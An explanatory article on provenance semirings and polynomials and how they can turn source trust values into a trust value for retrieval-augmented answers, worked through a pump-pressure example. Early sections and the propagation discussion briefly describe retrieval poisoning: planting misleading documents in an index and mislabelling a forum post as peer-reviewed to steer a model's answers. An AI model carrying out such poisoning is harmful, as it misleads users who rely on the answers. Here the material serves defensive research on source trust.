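# Algebraic provenance tracking: computing how far to trust an output built from mixed sources

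## What a trust value for an answer is meant to say

Algebraic provenance tracking is a method from database research that records, as an algebraic expression, which inputs produced an output and how they combined. Replacing each input in the expression with a number for its trustworthiness, then evaluating the expression, gives a number for the output. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, recount that people once trusted databases because a central authority controlled what went into them. That reason for trust no longer held once people began copying and combining data across the internet with nobody in charge of its quality. A provenance record helps readers judge results built from such data.

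The same problem has returned in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system fetches documents and gives them to a language model along with a question. Here, a source is a document, record or tool result that enters the system and has an identifiable origin. A trust value is a level, or a number from 0 to 1, that someone assigns to a source or computes for an output. A trust value is easier to interpret for a manual or a forum post than for the finished answer, where its meaning depends on how the system produces the answer.

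### From documents to an answer

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the path from raw documents to the delivered response into six stages. For questions of trust, it is convenient to treat indexing as part of collection and to add a stage for what happens to an answer after delivery.

The operator first collects manuals, web pages, internal records and the output of other programs. Software splits the texts into passages and computes an embedding for each, a list of numbers that places passages on similar subjects close together. A regulator's record and an anonymous post are now in the same index and format, and if the index doesn't store where each passage came from, later steps can't take its source into account. Of the 64 attacks that Xu and colleagues review, 42 start at this stage, since someone who plants a poisoned document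 can steer answers without changing the model or the user's question.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) write standard retrieval-augmented generation as $\hat{y} = G(q, R(q, D))$, where $\hat{y}$ is the answer, $q$ the question, $D$ the database, $R$ the retriever, which returns the documents most similar to the question, and $G$ the language model. Nothing in that expression depends on who wrote a document. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) point out in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that a peer-reviewed clinical guideline and an AI-generated health post can have nearly the same embedding if they cover the same subject.

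Some systems then re-rank what the retriever found, which is the first step where trust can affect the ranking. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon multiply each document's similarity to the question by a fixed value for its type of origin. A user's post (value 0.40) with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.36, so it ranks below a journal article (value 0.95) with a similarity of 0.6, which scores 0.57. They tested this on 120 health documents, ten of which they had written to mislead. The effect in this small trial was weak. The average share of misleading documents among the top five fell from 0.32 to 0.28, and the share rose on two of the ten questions. The score also combines relevance with trust, so a document may rank third because of either one.

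Software then pastes the surviving passages into the context, all the text the language model receives when it produces the answer. Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, put each document's trust score beside it and instruct the model to rely more on documents with higher scores. This is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the instruction.

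The model then writes the answer, drawing on the context and its training data. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how thirteen open-weight models, now dated, resolve a conflict between two tables about an invented person, building or product when each table is attributed to a different source. The models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social-media users. Repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference. Because models sometimes ignore the documents altogether, the system in *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) keeps two scores for each supplier of data. One tracks the supplier's reliability, based on users' feedback, and the other how much the model used the supplier's documents.

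People also publish answers, and retrievers then collect them as documents. In *RAG Collapse* (2026), Druck and Smith, who work at a marketing firm, had models expand their own answers into articles and fed the articles back as documents. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the responses converged until the model gave essentially the same one every time. This makes trust harder to track, because each article enters the index as a new source with a new origin. Unless someone has kept a record of the documents that shaped it, nobody can trace the article back to them.

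### Integrity and credence

Suppose the assistant prints "0.8" beside its answer. A security engineer and an ordinary reader may take that number to answer different questions.

The engineer wants to know whether an untrusted party could have influenced the output. This is a question of integrity. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, credit Biba with the observation that integrity mirrors confidentiality: secrets must not flow to the wrong destinations, and information must not flow in from the wrong sources. Birgisson, Russo and Sabelfeld, in *Unifying Facets of Information Integrity*, give an exact condition for computer programs, which carries over to an assistant as follows. Let $t$ be the contents of the trusted sources, $u$ the contents of the untrusted ones, and $A(t, u)$ the answer. The answer has integrity if

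$$A(t, u) = A(t, u') \quad \text{for every } u \text{ and } u'.$$

An answer is trusted if it would have been the same whatever outsiders had written. Checking that what they did write is correct does not establish this, because the condition covers everything they might have written. Systems that attach security labels to data are cautious about this. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), for example, anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted.

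To decide whether to believe an answer, a reader needs to know its credence, which is how likely it is to be true given its sources. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015), a study from Google, similarly defines the accuracy of a web page or site as the probability that a value it provides for a fact is correct. In the paper's simplest model, a page with accuracy $a$ states the true value with probability $a$ and each of $n$ false values with probability $(1-a)/n$, independently of other pages.

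Under that model, integrity and credence can move in opposite directions. An assistant looks up the year a bridge opened, and eleven years are equally likely at the outset. An encyclopedia with accuracy 0.8 gives 1932, so the credence in 1932 is 0.8. Then an anonymous commenter with accuracy 0.3 independently gives 1932 as well. If 1932 is right, the probability that both sources give it is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. Under each of the ten alternatives, that probability is 0.02 × 0.07 = 0.0014. Credence rises to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.014), or about 0.94. But a labelling system would now mark the answer untrusted, because it derives partly from the anonymous comment.

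If the claim were yes-or-no, the same commenter's agreement would lower the credence from 0.8 to about 0.63, because with only one way of being wrong, being right three times in ten is worse than chance. The effect of a trust value of 0.3 on credence therefore depends on what the value is a probability of.

An answer can also be false when no outsider has influenced it. For example, it may repeat a misprint from a manual that the manufacturer signed and nobody tampered with. Sabelfeld and Myers note that a system can spoil its data without any outside contact, simply by computing wrongly. Birgisson and colleagues use "integrity" for both correctness and information flow, but they treat the two as inherently distinct, even though a single monitoring program can enforce both.

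In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) collected ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions and gradually added twenty AI-written articles composed from those pages. By the end, two thirds of the pool and about 80% of the top ten results were synthetic, but the accuracy of the answers stayed near 70% throughout. An automated judge rated 67% of the synthetic articles correct, against 52% of the original pages. A trust value that marks down AI-written text would therefore have fallen steeply, while one that tracks whether the answers are true should hardly have changed.

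*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to record the work of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act. It makes a related distinction between what influenced a decision and what supports it. A false entry in an agent's memory, for example, may trigger an action without supporting it. Integrity depends on what influenced the decision, while credence depends on what supports it, so assessing both requires a record of both relations.

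### Where the first numbers come from

On either reading, the calculation starts from trust values already assigned to the sources. Authenticated origin is probably the firmest basis for these values, and also the narrowest. C2PA, a standards body, publishes the specification for Content Credentials, which are cryptographically signed records of a file's history. A valid credential shows that nobody has altered the record and that the signer is on a known trust list, but not whether the record is true (C2PA, 2025). This evidence is close to what an integrity check needs, but for credence someone still has to estimate how often the signer is right.

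The estimate can come from past accuracy. Dong and colleagues extracted 2.8 billion facts from the web and used them to score 119 million pages. The reasoning is circular, since a page is accurate if its facts are correct, and a fact is probably correct if accurate pages state it. Their procedure therefore starts every page at a default accuracy of 0.8 and updates the two estimates in turn until they stabilize. Hwang and colleagues do something similar for RAG, to avoid manual fact-checking. They answer the same test questions from each publisher's documents separately, take a weighted vote, score each publisher by how often it agreed with the winning answer, and repeat. Both methods work when sources make different mistakes. If most sources repeat the same mistake, a source that has it right gets a lower score.

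People often assign the numbers by hand. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon give peer-reviewed work 0.95, government publications 0.90, blogs 0.50 and AI-generated text 0.30, and say that these values are assumptions. Li and Chen need users to rate only a few documents. They then spread those ratings over a graph that links documents that agree, contradict each other or share an origin.

That graph shows why no propagation rule can repair a wrong starting value. The method searches for trust scores $\tau$ that keep a total penalty small. Two documents that support each other incur $(\tau_i - \tau_j)^2$, and two that contradict each other incur $(\tau_i + \tau_j - 1)^2$. Replacing every $\tau$ by $1 - \tau$ leaves each of these penalties unchanged, so agreement and conflict can sort documents into groups, but only the users' ratings can indicate which group is reliable. If a rating is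 wrong, the error spreads along the links, and nothing in the calculation reveals it. Li and Chen prove a limit on how far a changed rating can move another document's score, and the limit shrinks geometrically with each link in between.

Any rule whose only inputs are the trust values and the provenance record returns the same number for a genuine manual as for a forgery that passed as genuine. In the re-ranking scheme above, an adversary who gets a misleading post labelled as peer-reviewed raises the post's multiplier from 0.40 to 0.95. New evidence about the post can correct this, but only when someone uses it to change the rule's inputs.

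### The pump

A technician asks an assistant whether a certain pump may run at 10 bar, and the retriever returns three sources. A regulator's register, $r$, with trust value 0.9, identifies the pump's housing. The maker's manual, $m$, with trust value 0.8, gives the pressure limit for that housing, which is above 10 bar. The author of a forum post, $f$, with trust value 0.3, states that the pump may run at 10 bar. The assistant answers yes.

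The register is no use alone because it contains no pressures, and the manual is no use until one knows which housing the pump has. The post can be used without either. On the credence reading, we take each number to be the chance that one can rely on the source for what it states. If one can't, its statement is no evidence either way. We define the numbers this way to avoid the problem with yes-or-no claims.

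A cautious engineer might give the answer a trust value of 0.3, because the model read the post and a stranger may have swayed it. A colleague could object that the register and the manual establish the answer without the post, and that it would be odd for another document that agrees to lower the trust value. That still leaves open whether the value should be 0.8, for the weaker of the two documents, or something lower, since both have to be right. It is also unclear whether the post's agreement should count for anything.

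## Recording how each source was used: semirings and provenance polynomials

To settle their dispute, the engineer and the colleague need a provenance record that shows both which three sources are behind the pump answer and how the system combined them. A list of the sources isn't enough to calculate anything from the trust values, because it leaves out that the register and the manual support the answer only when used together.

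In *Provenance Semirings* (2007), Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen worked out such a record for databases. Researchers already had separate methods for databases with missing information, databases with probabilities, tables that hold several copies of a row, and tracing results back to their inputs. Each method attached its own kind of note to every row, but the calculations on the notes looked strikingly alike. Green and colleagues replaced them with a single method, which multiplies the inputs' notes when a result needs all of the inputs (joint use) and adds the notes when any one input is enough (alternative use).

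### Tables with annotations

A database table, or relation, is a collection of rows with the same columns. Green and colleagues define an annotated relation as a function $R$ that assigns each possible row $t$ an annotation $R(t)$ from some set $K$ that contains a 0 and a 1. Rows not in the table get 0, and only finitely many rows get a nonzero annotation. If $K$ consists of "false" and "true", the annotated relation is an ordinary table. If $K$ is the natural numbers, $R(t)$ is the number of copies of $t$.

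A query builds a new table out of old ones. Positive queries combine rows and never test for the absence of one. They use four main operations, each with a rule for annotating a row $t$ of the result:

| Operation | What it does | Annotation of $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Union | Puts the rows of two tables into one | $R(t) + S(t)$ |
| Projection | Keeps only some of the columns | The sum of $R(t')$ over all rows $t'$ that turn into $t$ |
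| Selection | Keeps only the rows that pass a test $P$ | $R(t) \cdot P(t)$, where $P(t)$ is 1 if $t$ passes and 0 if it fails |
| Join | Pairs rows of two tables that agree on their shared columns | $R(t_1) \cdot S(t_2)$, where $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the paired rows |

Projection adds the annotations of rows that become identical when a column is dropped, because any one of those rows is enough to produce the output row.

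### Why the annotations must form a semiring

So far, $+$ and $\cdot$ could be any two operations on $K$. What restricts them is that database software rearranges queries to make them run faster. Suppose a query looks up pumps from a register $R$ in two manuals, $S$ and $T$. The software can merge the manuals and join the result with the register, or it can join the register with each manual and merge afterwards. The rows come out the same either way:

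$$R \bowtie (S \cup T) = (R \bowtie S) \cup (R \bowtie T).$$

The annotations should also be the same, because a trust value that changed with the software's choice of plan would be useless. Suppose each table holds one row, with annotations $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the rows match. The rules above give the left side the annotation $a(b + c)$ and the right side $ab + ac$. The query identity therefore requires $K$ to satisfy the distributive law.

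Green and colleagues prove that the usual identities for positive queries hold exactly when $(K, +, \cdot, 0, 1)$ is a commutative semiring, which means that:

- addition is associative and commutative, and $a + 0 = a$;
- multiplication is associative and commutative, and $a \cdot 1 = a$;
- $a(b + c) = ab + ac$;
- $a \cdot 0 = 0$.

These are the laws of school arithmetic without subtraction or division. Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011) match eight query identities one-to-one with eight laws in *On the Limitations of Provenance for Queries With Difference*.

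Green and colleagues leave two familiar identities off the list so that the framework can cover counting. In tables without duplicate rows, merging a table with itself changes nothing, and neither does joining it with itself. These identities fail when copies count. For example, if a table holds a row twice, merging the table with itself gives four copies of that row. Without the two identities, queries that always return the same rows can annotate them differently.

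### Keeping the sums and products unevaluated

One can postpone the choice of $K$ by giving each source row its own symbol, called a provenance token, and writing down the sums and products without evaluating them. The results are provenance polynomials, which have tokens as variables and natural numbers as coefficients. These polynomials themselves form a commutative semiring, written $\mathbb{N}[X]$, where $X$ is the set of tokens. All rows from the same document can share one token.

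Green and colleagues illustrate this with a table of three rows. They call the tokens $p$, $r$ and $s$, but $r$ already stands for the pump register, so let them be $x$, $y$ and $z$:

| First | Middle | Last | Token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | $x$ |
| D | B | E | $y$ |
| F | G | E | $z$ |

The query pairs rows that agree in the middle column or the last column, and a row can be paired with itself. For each pair, it returns the first entry of one row with the last entry of the other. The query is a union of two joins, one on each of those columns, so a pair that agrees in both counts twice.

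In the output (D, E), the D can come only from row $y$, while the E can come from row $y$ or row $z$. Row $y$ paired with itself agrees in both columns, which gives $y \cdot y + y \cdot y = 2y^2$. Row $y$ paired with row $z$ agrees only in the last column, which gives $yz$. The polynomial of (D, E) is therefore $2y^2 + yz$. The same reasoning gives $2z^2 + yz$ for (F, E).

Each product in such a sum is one way to derive the output. Its coefficient is the number of derivations of that form, and each exponent is the number of times such a derivation uses the source (Dannert, Grädel and colleagues, 2019, *Generalized Absorptive Polynomials and Provenance Semantics for Fixed-Point Logic*). So (D, E) has three derivations. Two of them use row $y$ twice, and the third uses $y$ and $z$ once each.

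An older kind of record lists only the contributing rows, which are $\{y, z\}$ for both outputs. If row $z$ turns out to be a forgery, (D, E) survives because two of its derivations use $y$ alone, but (F, E) must be removed because all three of its derivations use $z$. Green and colleagues point out that the list does not show this difference, although it matters whenever one row is less trusted than the other.

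### Record once, evaluate later

Two results allow a trust value to be calculated from the polynomial instead of from the original tables.

The first concerns homomorphisms. A homomorphism is a mapping $h$ from one semiring to another that preserves addition, multiplication, 0 and 1. Green and colleagues prove that

$$h(q(R)) = q(h(R))$$

holds for every positive query $q$ and every annotated relation $R$ exactly when $h$ is a homomorphism. One may run the query and then translate the annotations of the results, or translate the annotations of the inputs and then run the query. The "if" half is easy to believe, because the rules for the operations use nothing but sums, products, 0 and 1, so $h$ passes through them one step at a time.

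The homomorphism condition excludes some translations that look natural. Replacing a row's number of copies with whether there is "at least one" is a homomorphism, but using "at least two" is not, because two rows with one copy each can merge into a row that passes the test when neither original row does. An operator who wants answers with at least two derivations therefore has to count first and apply the test at the end.

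The second result is that polynomials are the most general annotations of this kind. Choose any commutative semiring $K$ and any value $v(x)$ in it for each token $x$. Then exactly one homomorphism from $\mathbb{N}[X]$ to $K$ sends every token to its chosen value. This homomorphism, $\mathrm{Eval}_v$, substitutes the values and calculates the result with the operations of $K$. If $\bar{R}$ is the table with tokens as annotations and $R$ the same table with the chosen values, then

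$$q(R) = \mathrm{Eval}_v(q(\bar{R})).$$

This is the factorisation theorem, which states that the query's result in any commutative semiring can be computed by substituting values into the polynomial. To check this on the example, suppose the three rows occur 2, 5 and 1 times. Substituting $y = 5$ and $z = 1$ gives $2 \cdot 25 + 5 = 55$ copies of (D, E) and $2 + 5 = 7$ copies of (F, E). Running the query directly on the table with these duplicates gives the same counts.

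Tannen (2017), in *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance*, sums up the practical benefit as "Do it once and use it repeatedly". In an example from that talk, one zoologist notes that cats eat mice and rats, and another notes that mice are grey or red and that rats are grey. Joining the two sets of notes gives the colours of cats' food. Grey has two derivations, one through mice and one through rats, while red has only one, through mice.

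Suppose that the notes on diet are public, those on the colours of mice are top secret, and the one on rats is confidential. A derivation requires the strictest clearance among its inputs, but a reader can choose the derivation with the lowest requirement. The answer "grey" therefore requires confidential clearance, and "red" requires top secret. With a different semiring and different substituted values, the same polynomials give prices. If each note on diet costs \$10, and the notes on grey mice, red mice and grey rats cost \$6, \$1 and \$8, the cheapest way to buy the answer "grey" costs \$16, and "red" costs \$11.

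Trust values work the same way once someone has chosen a semiring for them. An operator who loses confidence in a publisher can change that publisher's value and re-evaluate the stored polynomials without rerunning any queries.

### The pump answer

In the pump example, suppose the assistant answers by running a database query. The register is a table of pumps and their housings, and its row for this pump has the token $r$. The manual is a table of housings and their pressure limits, and its row for this pump's housing has the token $m$. A third table lists pumps and the operating pressures that forum users claim are allowed, and the row from the forum post has the token $f$.

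The query joins the register and the manual on the housing, so the combined row has the annotation $rm$. It then selects the rows with a limit of at least 10 bar. The pump's row passes, and multiplying by 1 leaves $rm$. Projection drops everything but the name of the pump. Finally, the query merges the result with the pumps for which a post claims 10 bar, which adds $f$. The provenance polynomial of the answer is

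$$rm + f.$$

Now suppose the regulator withdraws the register. Setting $r$ to 0 gives $0 \cdot m + f = f$. The manual drops out as well, although nobody has questioned it, because it supports the answer only together with the register. The answer then depends entirely on a stranger's forum post. If the forum deletes the post instead, $rm$ remains. If both the register and the post go, the polynomial is 0 and the answer has no support. By the factorisation theorem, rerunning the query without the removed sources would give the same results.

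A second manual that arrives next week may allow a derivation for which the polynomial has no term. Changing the values of $r$, $m$ and $f$ can't add that term, so the operator has to run the query again, at least on the new document.

The polynomial also helps with the engineer's worry about integrity. If setting the tokens of all untrusted sources to 0 leaves something other than 0, the trusted sources are enough to produce the answer. Adding rows to the input of a positive query never removes a result, so no forum post could have made the answer disappear. For the pump, setting $f$ to 0 leaves $rm$, so the answer "yes" has integrity even though an untrusted post also supports it. Labeling everything derived partly from untrusted data as untrusted would miss this. The argument depends on the database executing the query exactly as written, and a language model that has read the post isn't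 guaranteed to do that.

### What coarser records forget

A full polynomial is often more than one needs, and discarding parts of it gives a series of simpler records:

| Record | Output (D, E) | Output (F, E) | Pump answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | $2y^2 + yz$ | $2z^2 + yz$ | $rm + f$ |
| Without coefficients | $y^2 + yz$ | $z^2 + yz$ | $rm + f$ |
| Sets of witnesses | $\{y\}, \{y,z\}$ | $\{z\}, \{y,z\}$ | $\{r,m\}, \{f\}$ |
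| Minimal witnesses | $\{y\}$ | $\{z\}$ | $\{r,m\}, \{f\}$ |
| Lineage | $\{y,z\}$ | $\{y,z\}$ | $\{r,m,f\}$ |

Dropping the coefficients loses the number of derivations. Dropping the exponents as well loses how often a derivation uses a source, and leaves sets of witnesses, also called why-provenance. A witness is a set of sources that together suffice for the output. Lineage pours all the witnesses into one set, and that is the step at which (D, E) and (F, E) become indistinguishable. It is also where the pump answer loses the fact that the manual needs the register and the post does not. (Green and colleagues call this single set why-provenance, but most later authors call it lineage and keep the other name for the witnesses.)

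Cheney and colleagues prove that each of these records can be derived from the polynomial by one or more homomorphisms. An operator who stores polynomials can therefore produce any of the other records later, but cannot recover the polynomials from lineage alone. Lineage loses so much because it takes the union of the source sets whether the sources were used jointly or as alternatives. Cheney and colleagues also add a special mark for absent rows, because if the empty set marked them, joining a row with an absent one would return the first row's sources instead of marking the result absent.

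A minimal witness is a witness that contains no smaller witness. Equivalent positive queries always have the same minimal witnesses, but they can give different polynomials and lineages. For example, take a new table with two rows that share their first entry, and let their tokens be $x$ and $y$. One query returns the table as it is. Another returns each row for which some row has the same first entry, which is always true because the row itself qualifies. The two queries return the same rows, but the first annotates row $x$ with $x$ and the second annotates it with $x^2 + xy$. The row's lineage is $\{x\}$ under the first query and $\{x, y\}$ under the second, while its only minimal witness is $\{x\}$ under both.

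Minimal witnesses may be the better record for judging whether to believe an output, since a roundabout query cannot make the output appear to depend on more than it does. But they leave out too much for an audit of what the system actually read. The example shows that one cannot even recover the lineage from them.

All of these records annotate whole rows. When the query joins the register and the manual, the resulting row contains a housing and a pressure limit, and the annotation $rm$ covers both, although the limit comes from the manual alone. Tracking where each value was copied from requires what Cheney and colleagues call where-provenance, which they prove no semiring can express. If a query swaps two columns with equal entries, the semiring annotation stays the same, but the origin of each column's entry changes.

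### Loops

Some questions require following a chain of unknown length, as when a manual refers to a standard that refers to another standard. A recursive query does this by applying its own rules again to the results. Suppose the rules are that one document leads to another if it cites it, or if it leads to some third document that leads to the other. Now let a document cite itself, and let $e$ be the token of that citation. The polynomial $v$ for "this document leads to itself" has to satisfy

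$$v = e + v^2,$$

because the connection is either the citation or two connections in a row. Substituting the equation into itself over and over gives

$$v = e + e^2 + 2e^3 + 5e^4 + 14e^5 + \cdots$$

Each coefficient counts the ways to assemble a chain of a given length, and the sum has infinitely many terms. Green and colleagues therefore replace polynomials with formal power series, which allow infinite sums and infinite coefficients. The homomorphism and factorisation results still hold if the semirings have well-behaved infinite sums and the homomorphisms preserve them.

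Retrieval systems contain loops of this kind when a published answer comes back as a source for itself. If the number of derivations does not matter, a simple remedy is to add the law $a + ab = a$, called absorption. Under this law, a derivation adds nothing if it uses everything another derivation uses and more. Then $e + e^2 = e$, and the series reduces to $e$. Tannen notes that absorption makes the records for recursive queries finite polynomials again, and that they still support calculations of cost and confidence. Absorption also seems right for trust, because a document should not gain trust from a loop that leads back to it.

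### Sources that must be silent

The rules above cover only positive queries, which cannot take the difference of two tables. A technician would need a difference to find the pumps in the register that are *not* on a recall list. Semirings have no subtraction, so a rule for difference cannot simply subtract one annotation from the other.

The most common substitute for subtraction is an operation called monus, written $\ominus$. If $a \le b$ means that adding something to $a$ can give $b$, then $a \ominus b$ is the smallest $c$ for which $a \le b + c$. For natural numbers this is ordinary subtraction that stops at zero, so a row with five copies in one table and two in the other keeps three. *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (2011) proposes a different rule, under which a row disappears if it occurs in the second table at all and otherwise keeps its original annotation, so none of the five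 copies would remain.

Amsterdamer and colleagues show that the disagreement has no general solution. They list the identities that difference satisfies both in ordinary tables and in tables with copies, and prove that no definition can preserve all of them in every semiring. Monus satisfies all but one, which corresponds to the law

$$a(b \ominus c) = ab \ominus ac.$$

Security clearances violate the identity $a(b \ominus c) = ab \ominus ac$. Let $b$ be "secret", and let $a$ and $c$ both be "top secret". Since "secret" is easier to access than "top secret", $b \ominus c$ is "secret", and multiplying by $a$ gives "top secret". But $ab$ and $ac$ are both "top secret", so their difference is 0, which means that the row does not exist. One query therefore returns a top-secret row and the other returns no row, although a database would normally treat the two queries as interchangeable.

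The 2011 paper listed provenance polynomials among the semirings where the law holds. Sen, Karmakar and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus*, corrected this with computer-checked proofs and found that the law also fails for sets of witnesses. For polynomials, monus subtracts coefficients term by term. If $a = x + y$, $b = x$ and $c = y$, then $a(b \ominus c) = (x + y)x = x^2 + xy$, but $ab \ominus ac = (x^2 + xy) \ominus (xy + y^2) = x^2$.

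Many researchers accept this defect. Monus exists in almost every semiring used for annotations, and *Codd's Theorem for Databases over Semirings* (2025) uses it to extend a classic result that two query languages have equal expressive power. Grädel and Tannen (2024), in *Provenance Analysis and Semiring Semantics for First-Order Logic*, instead rewrite the query so that "not" applies only to individual facts. They give each fact two tokens, $n$ for its presence and $\bar{n}$ for its absence, and set $n\bar{n} = 0$ so that no derivation can rely on both.

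This suits questions of trust fairly well. Let $n$ stand for a recall notice and $\bar{n}$ for its absence. If the assistant may use the register and the manual only when no notice exists, the pump answer becomes $rm\bar{n} + f$. Someone then has to judge how far to trust the absence of a notice, which depends on how complete the recall list is and how carefully anyone searched it.

The integrity check relied on the fact that an untrusted source can only add answers to a positive query. Once a query contains "not", this no longer holds, however negation is handled. An untrusted source can then also remove answers, and withdrawing a source can add new ones.

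### What it costs to keep the record

Provenance polynomials can become enormous when multiplied out. Suppose a result needs 20 facts, and either of two sources is enough for each. The polynomial contains 40 tokens when written as a product of 20 sums, but it has $2^{20}$ terms, more than a million, when multiplied out. Senellart (2017), in *Provenance and Probabilities in Relational Databases*, therefore argues for storing provenance as a circuit, a network in which each addition or multiplication is a node that points to its inputs. Results that share an intermediate step can point to the same node.

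*ProvSQL* (Sen, Maniu and Senellart, 2025) describes a PostgreSQL extension that works this way. It gives every source row a random identifier and adds a node to the circuit for each operation a query performs. When a user later picks a semiring and supplies values for the sources, the software evaluates the relevant part of the circuit from the bottom up. In tests on databases of 1 to 10 gigabytes, recording provenance made a set of 18 queries take about two to three times as long in total. Tannen reports a lower overhead, about 30%, for Orchestra, an earlier system for sharing data between databases.

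Some queries did far worse than the average. One benchmark query, which computes eight summary figures over the largest table, ran out of memory on databases larger than 2 gigabytes. Calculating probabilities from the stored circuits also ran out of memory on 3 of the 29 test queries, even at the smallest database size. ProvSQL does not yet support recursive queries. Its circuit normally only grows, because deleting nodes would make the older results that depend on them uninterpretable.

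An assistant that answers from ten passages is unlikely to run into these limits, since a polynomial like $rm + f$ fits on one line. They matter more for a system that builds summaries from documents, answers from summaries, and new documents from answers. Such a system has to keep every intermediate record so that someone can still withdraw one of the original sources.

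## Turning the record into a trust value: minimum, product and probability

To turn the pump answer's polynomial, $rm + f$, into a trust value, an operator substitutes values for the three sources and decides what multiplication and addition should mean. With $r = 0.9$, $m = 0.8$ and $f = 0.3$ as before, four common choices give four different results:

| Rule | Joint use | Alternative use | Value of $rm + f$ | Question it answers |
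|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min–max | Minimum | Maximum | 0.8 | How good is the weakest source in the best derivation? |
| Product with maximum | Product | Maximum | 0.72 | How likely is the best derivation to have only reliable sources? |
| Probability | All the sources are reliable | At least one derivation holds | 0.804 | How likely is it that some derivation has only reliable sources? |
| Minimum over everything | Minimum | Minimum | 0.3 | How good is the worst source that played any part? |

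The product and probability rules assume that sources fail independently. The engineer who proposed 0.3 and the colleague who proposed about 0.8 were answering different questions.

### Yes-or-no policies in Orchestra

An operator can also divide the sources into trusted and untrusted instead of using numbers. Orchestra, a system built at the University of Pennsylvania, did this for biologists whose databases often contradicted one another. Each participant kept a separate database and imported rows from the others through mappings, rules for translating rows from one database's format into another's.

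*Update Exchange with Mappings and Provenance* (Green, Karvounarakis and colleagues, 2007) describes how a participant decides which rows to accept. The participant marks source rows as trusted or untrusted and attaches a condition to each mapping. The software then evaluates the provenance of every incoming row, reading multiplication as "and" and addition as "or", so a row is accepted if at least one of its derivations is fully trusted.

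In their example, one mapping produces a row from the source row $p_3$, and another mapping produces the same row from $p_1$ and $p_2$ together. A participant who distrusts $p_2$, or both $p_1$ and $p_2$, still accepts the row, because the derivation from $p_3$ uses neither. But if the participant distrusts $p_2$ and the first mapping, both derivations fail and the software rejects the row.

Giving each mapping its own token in the record is useful outside biology too. Suppose an unreliable program extracted the pump's pressure limit from a scan of the manual. With a token $s$ for that program, the record becomes $srm + f$, and an operator who distrusts the program can set $s$ to 0 without changing the trust value assigned to the manual.

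Orchestra's conditions could also depend on a row's contents. A participant might reject one database's entries on houseflies and accept everything from another database. Conditions accumulated along a chain of imports, since a participant received only what the previous one had accepted and could then reject more of it. Green, Karvounarakis and colleagues, in *Provenance in ORCHESTRA* (2010), add that one stored record could serve participants whose policies contradicted each other. It could also serve ranked policies, which scored rows so that the system kept the higher-scoring row when two conflicted. Sen and colleagues report that nobody can compile Orchestra any more, because some of the components it needs were on servers that have disappeared.

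### Minimum and maximum

If the sources have numerical ratings, a yes-or-no policy needs a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.8, the register and the manual both pass, so the policy accepts the pump answer. With a cut-off of 0.85, the manual fails, the post fails too, and the policy rejects the answer. The highest cut-off at which the policy still accepts is 0.8, which is the min–max value:

$$\max(\min(0.9, 0.8),\ 0.3) = 0.8.$$

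This holds for every provenance polynomial. A minimum reaches the cut-off when all of its inputs do, and a maximum reaches it when at least one does. Comparing values with a fixed cut-off is therefore a homomorphism from the min–max semiring to the yes-or-no semiring. A single min–max value determines the yes-or-no result for every cut-off.

The calculation uses only the order of the values, so it works as well for "official", "commercial" and "anonymous" as for numbers. This matters when an operator assigns the numbers by hand, because they may be confident that a journal deserves more trust than a blog but have no reason to call them 0.95 and 0.50. The result is also easy to explain, because it always equals the value of one source. Here that source is the manual, and more evidence for the register would not raise the result.

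The security clearances in the zoologists' example reverse this pattern, with joint use taking the stricter level and alternatives taking the less strict one. Grädel and Tannen (2018) define this as the access-control semiring in *Semiring Provenance for First-Order Model Checking*, where a level above top secret, "so secret that nobody can access it", serves as 0. They warn that the semiring's order is the opposite of the order of the levels as written. A programmer who overlooks the reversal and applies the clearance rule to trust numbers would compute $\min(\max(0.9, 0.8), 0.3) = 0.3$ for the pump.

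Min–max also does not account for how many sources a derivation needs. Suppose one answer requires three sources, each with value 0.85, and another requires a single source with value 0.8. Min–max scores the first answer 0.85 and the second 0.8. But if the sources fail independently, all three are reliable only about 61% of the time, so the second answer is safer.

### Products

Multiplying the values along a derivation takes its length into account. The register and the manual are both reliable with probability $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$, which exceeds the post's 0.3, so the trust value is 0.72. Grädel and Tannen call the combination of product and maximum the Viterbi semiring and treat its elements as confidence scores. The same operations find the most probable path through a hidden Markov model, a statistical model in which unobserved states produce the observations.

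In Tannen's example of the zoologists' notes, suppose each note on diet has a confidence of 0.9, and the notes on grey mice, grey rats and red mice have 0.6, 0.8 and 0.1. "Cats eat something grey" then gets the larger of $0.9 \times 0.6$ and $0.9 \times 0.8$, which is 0.72. "Cats eat something red" gets $0.9 \times 0.1$, which is 0.09.

Taking negative logarithms turns products into sums and the maximum into a minimum. The register then has a weight of 0.105, the manual 0.223 and the post 1.204. The lowest total weight of any derivation is 0.329, which converts back to a trust value of 0.72. Software for finding shortest paths can therefore also find the most trusted derivation, which helps when the record is a large network of documents.

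However, the product rule lowers the trust value of a derivation that uses the same source twice. The two equivalent queries from earlier annotate the same row with $x$ and with $x^2 + xy$. If $x = 0.8$ and $y = 0.9$, the first query gives 0.8, but the second gives $\max(0.64, 0.72) = 0.72$, even though the row and its source have not changed. Min–max gives 0.8 for both, because the minimum of 0.8 and 0.8 is 0.8.

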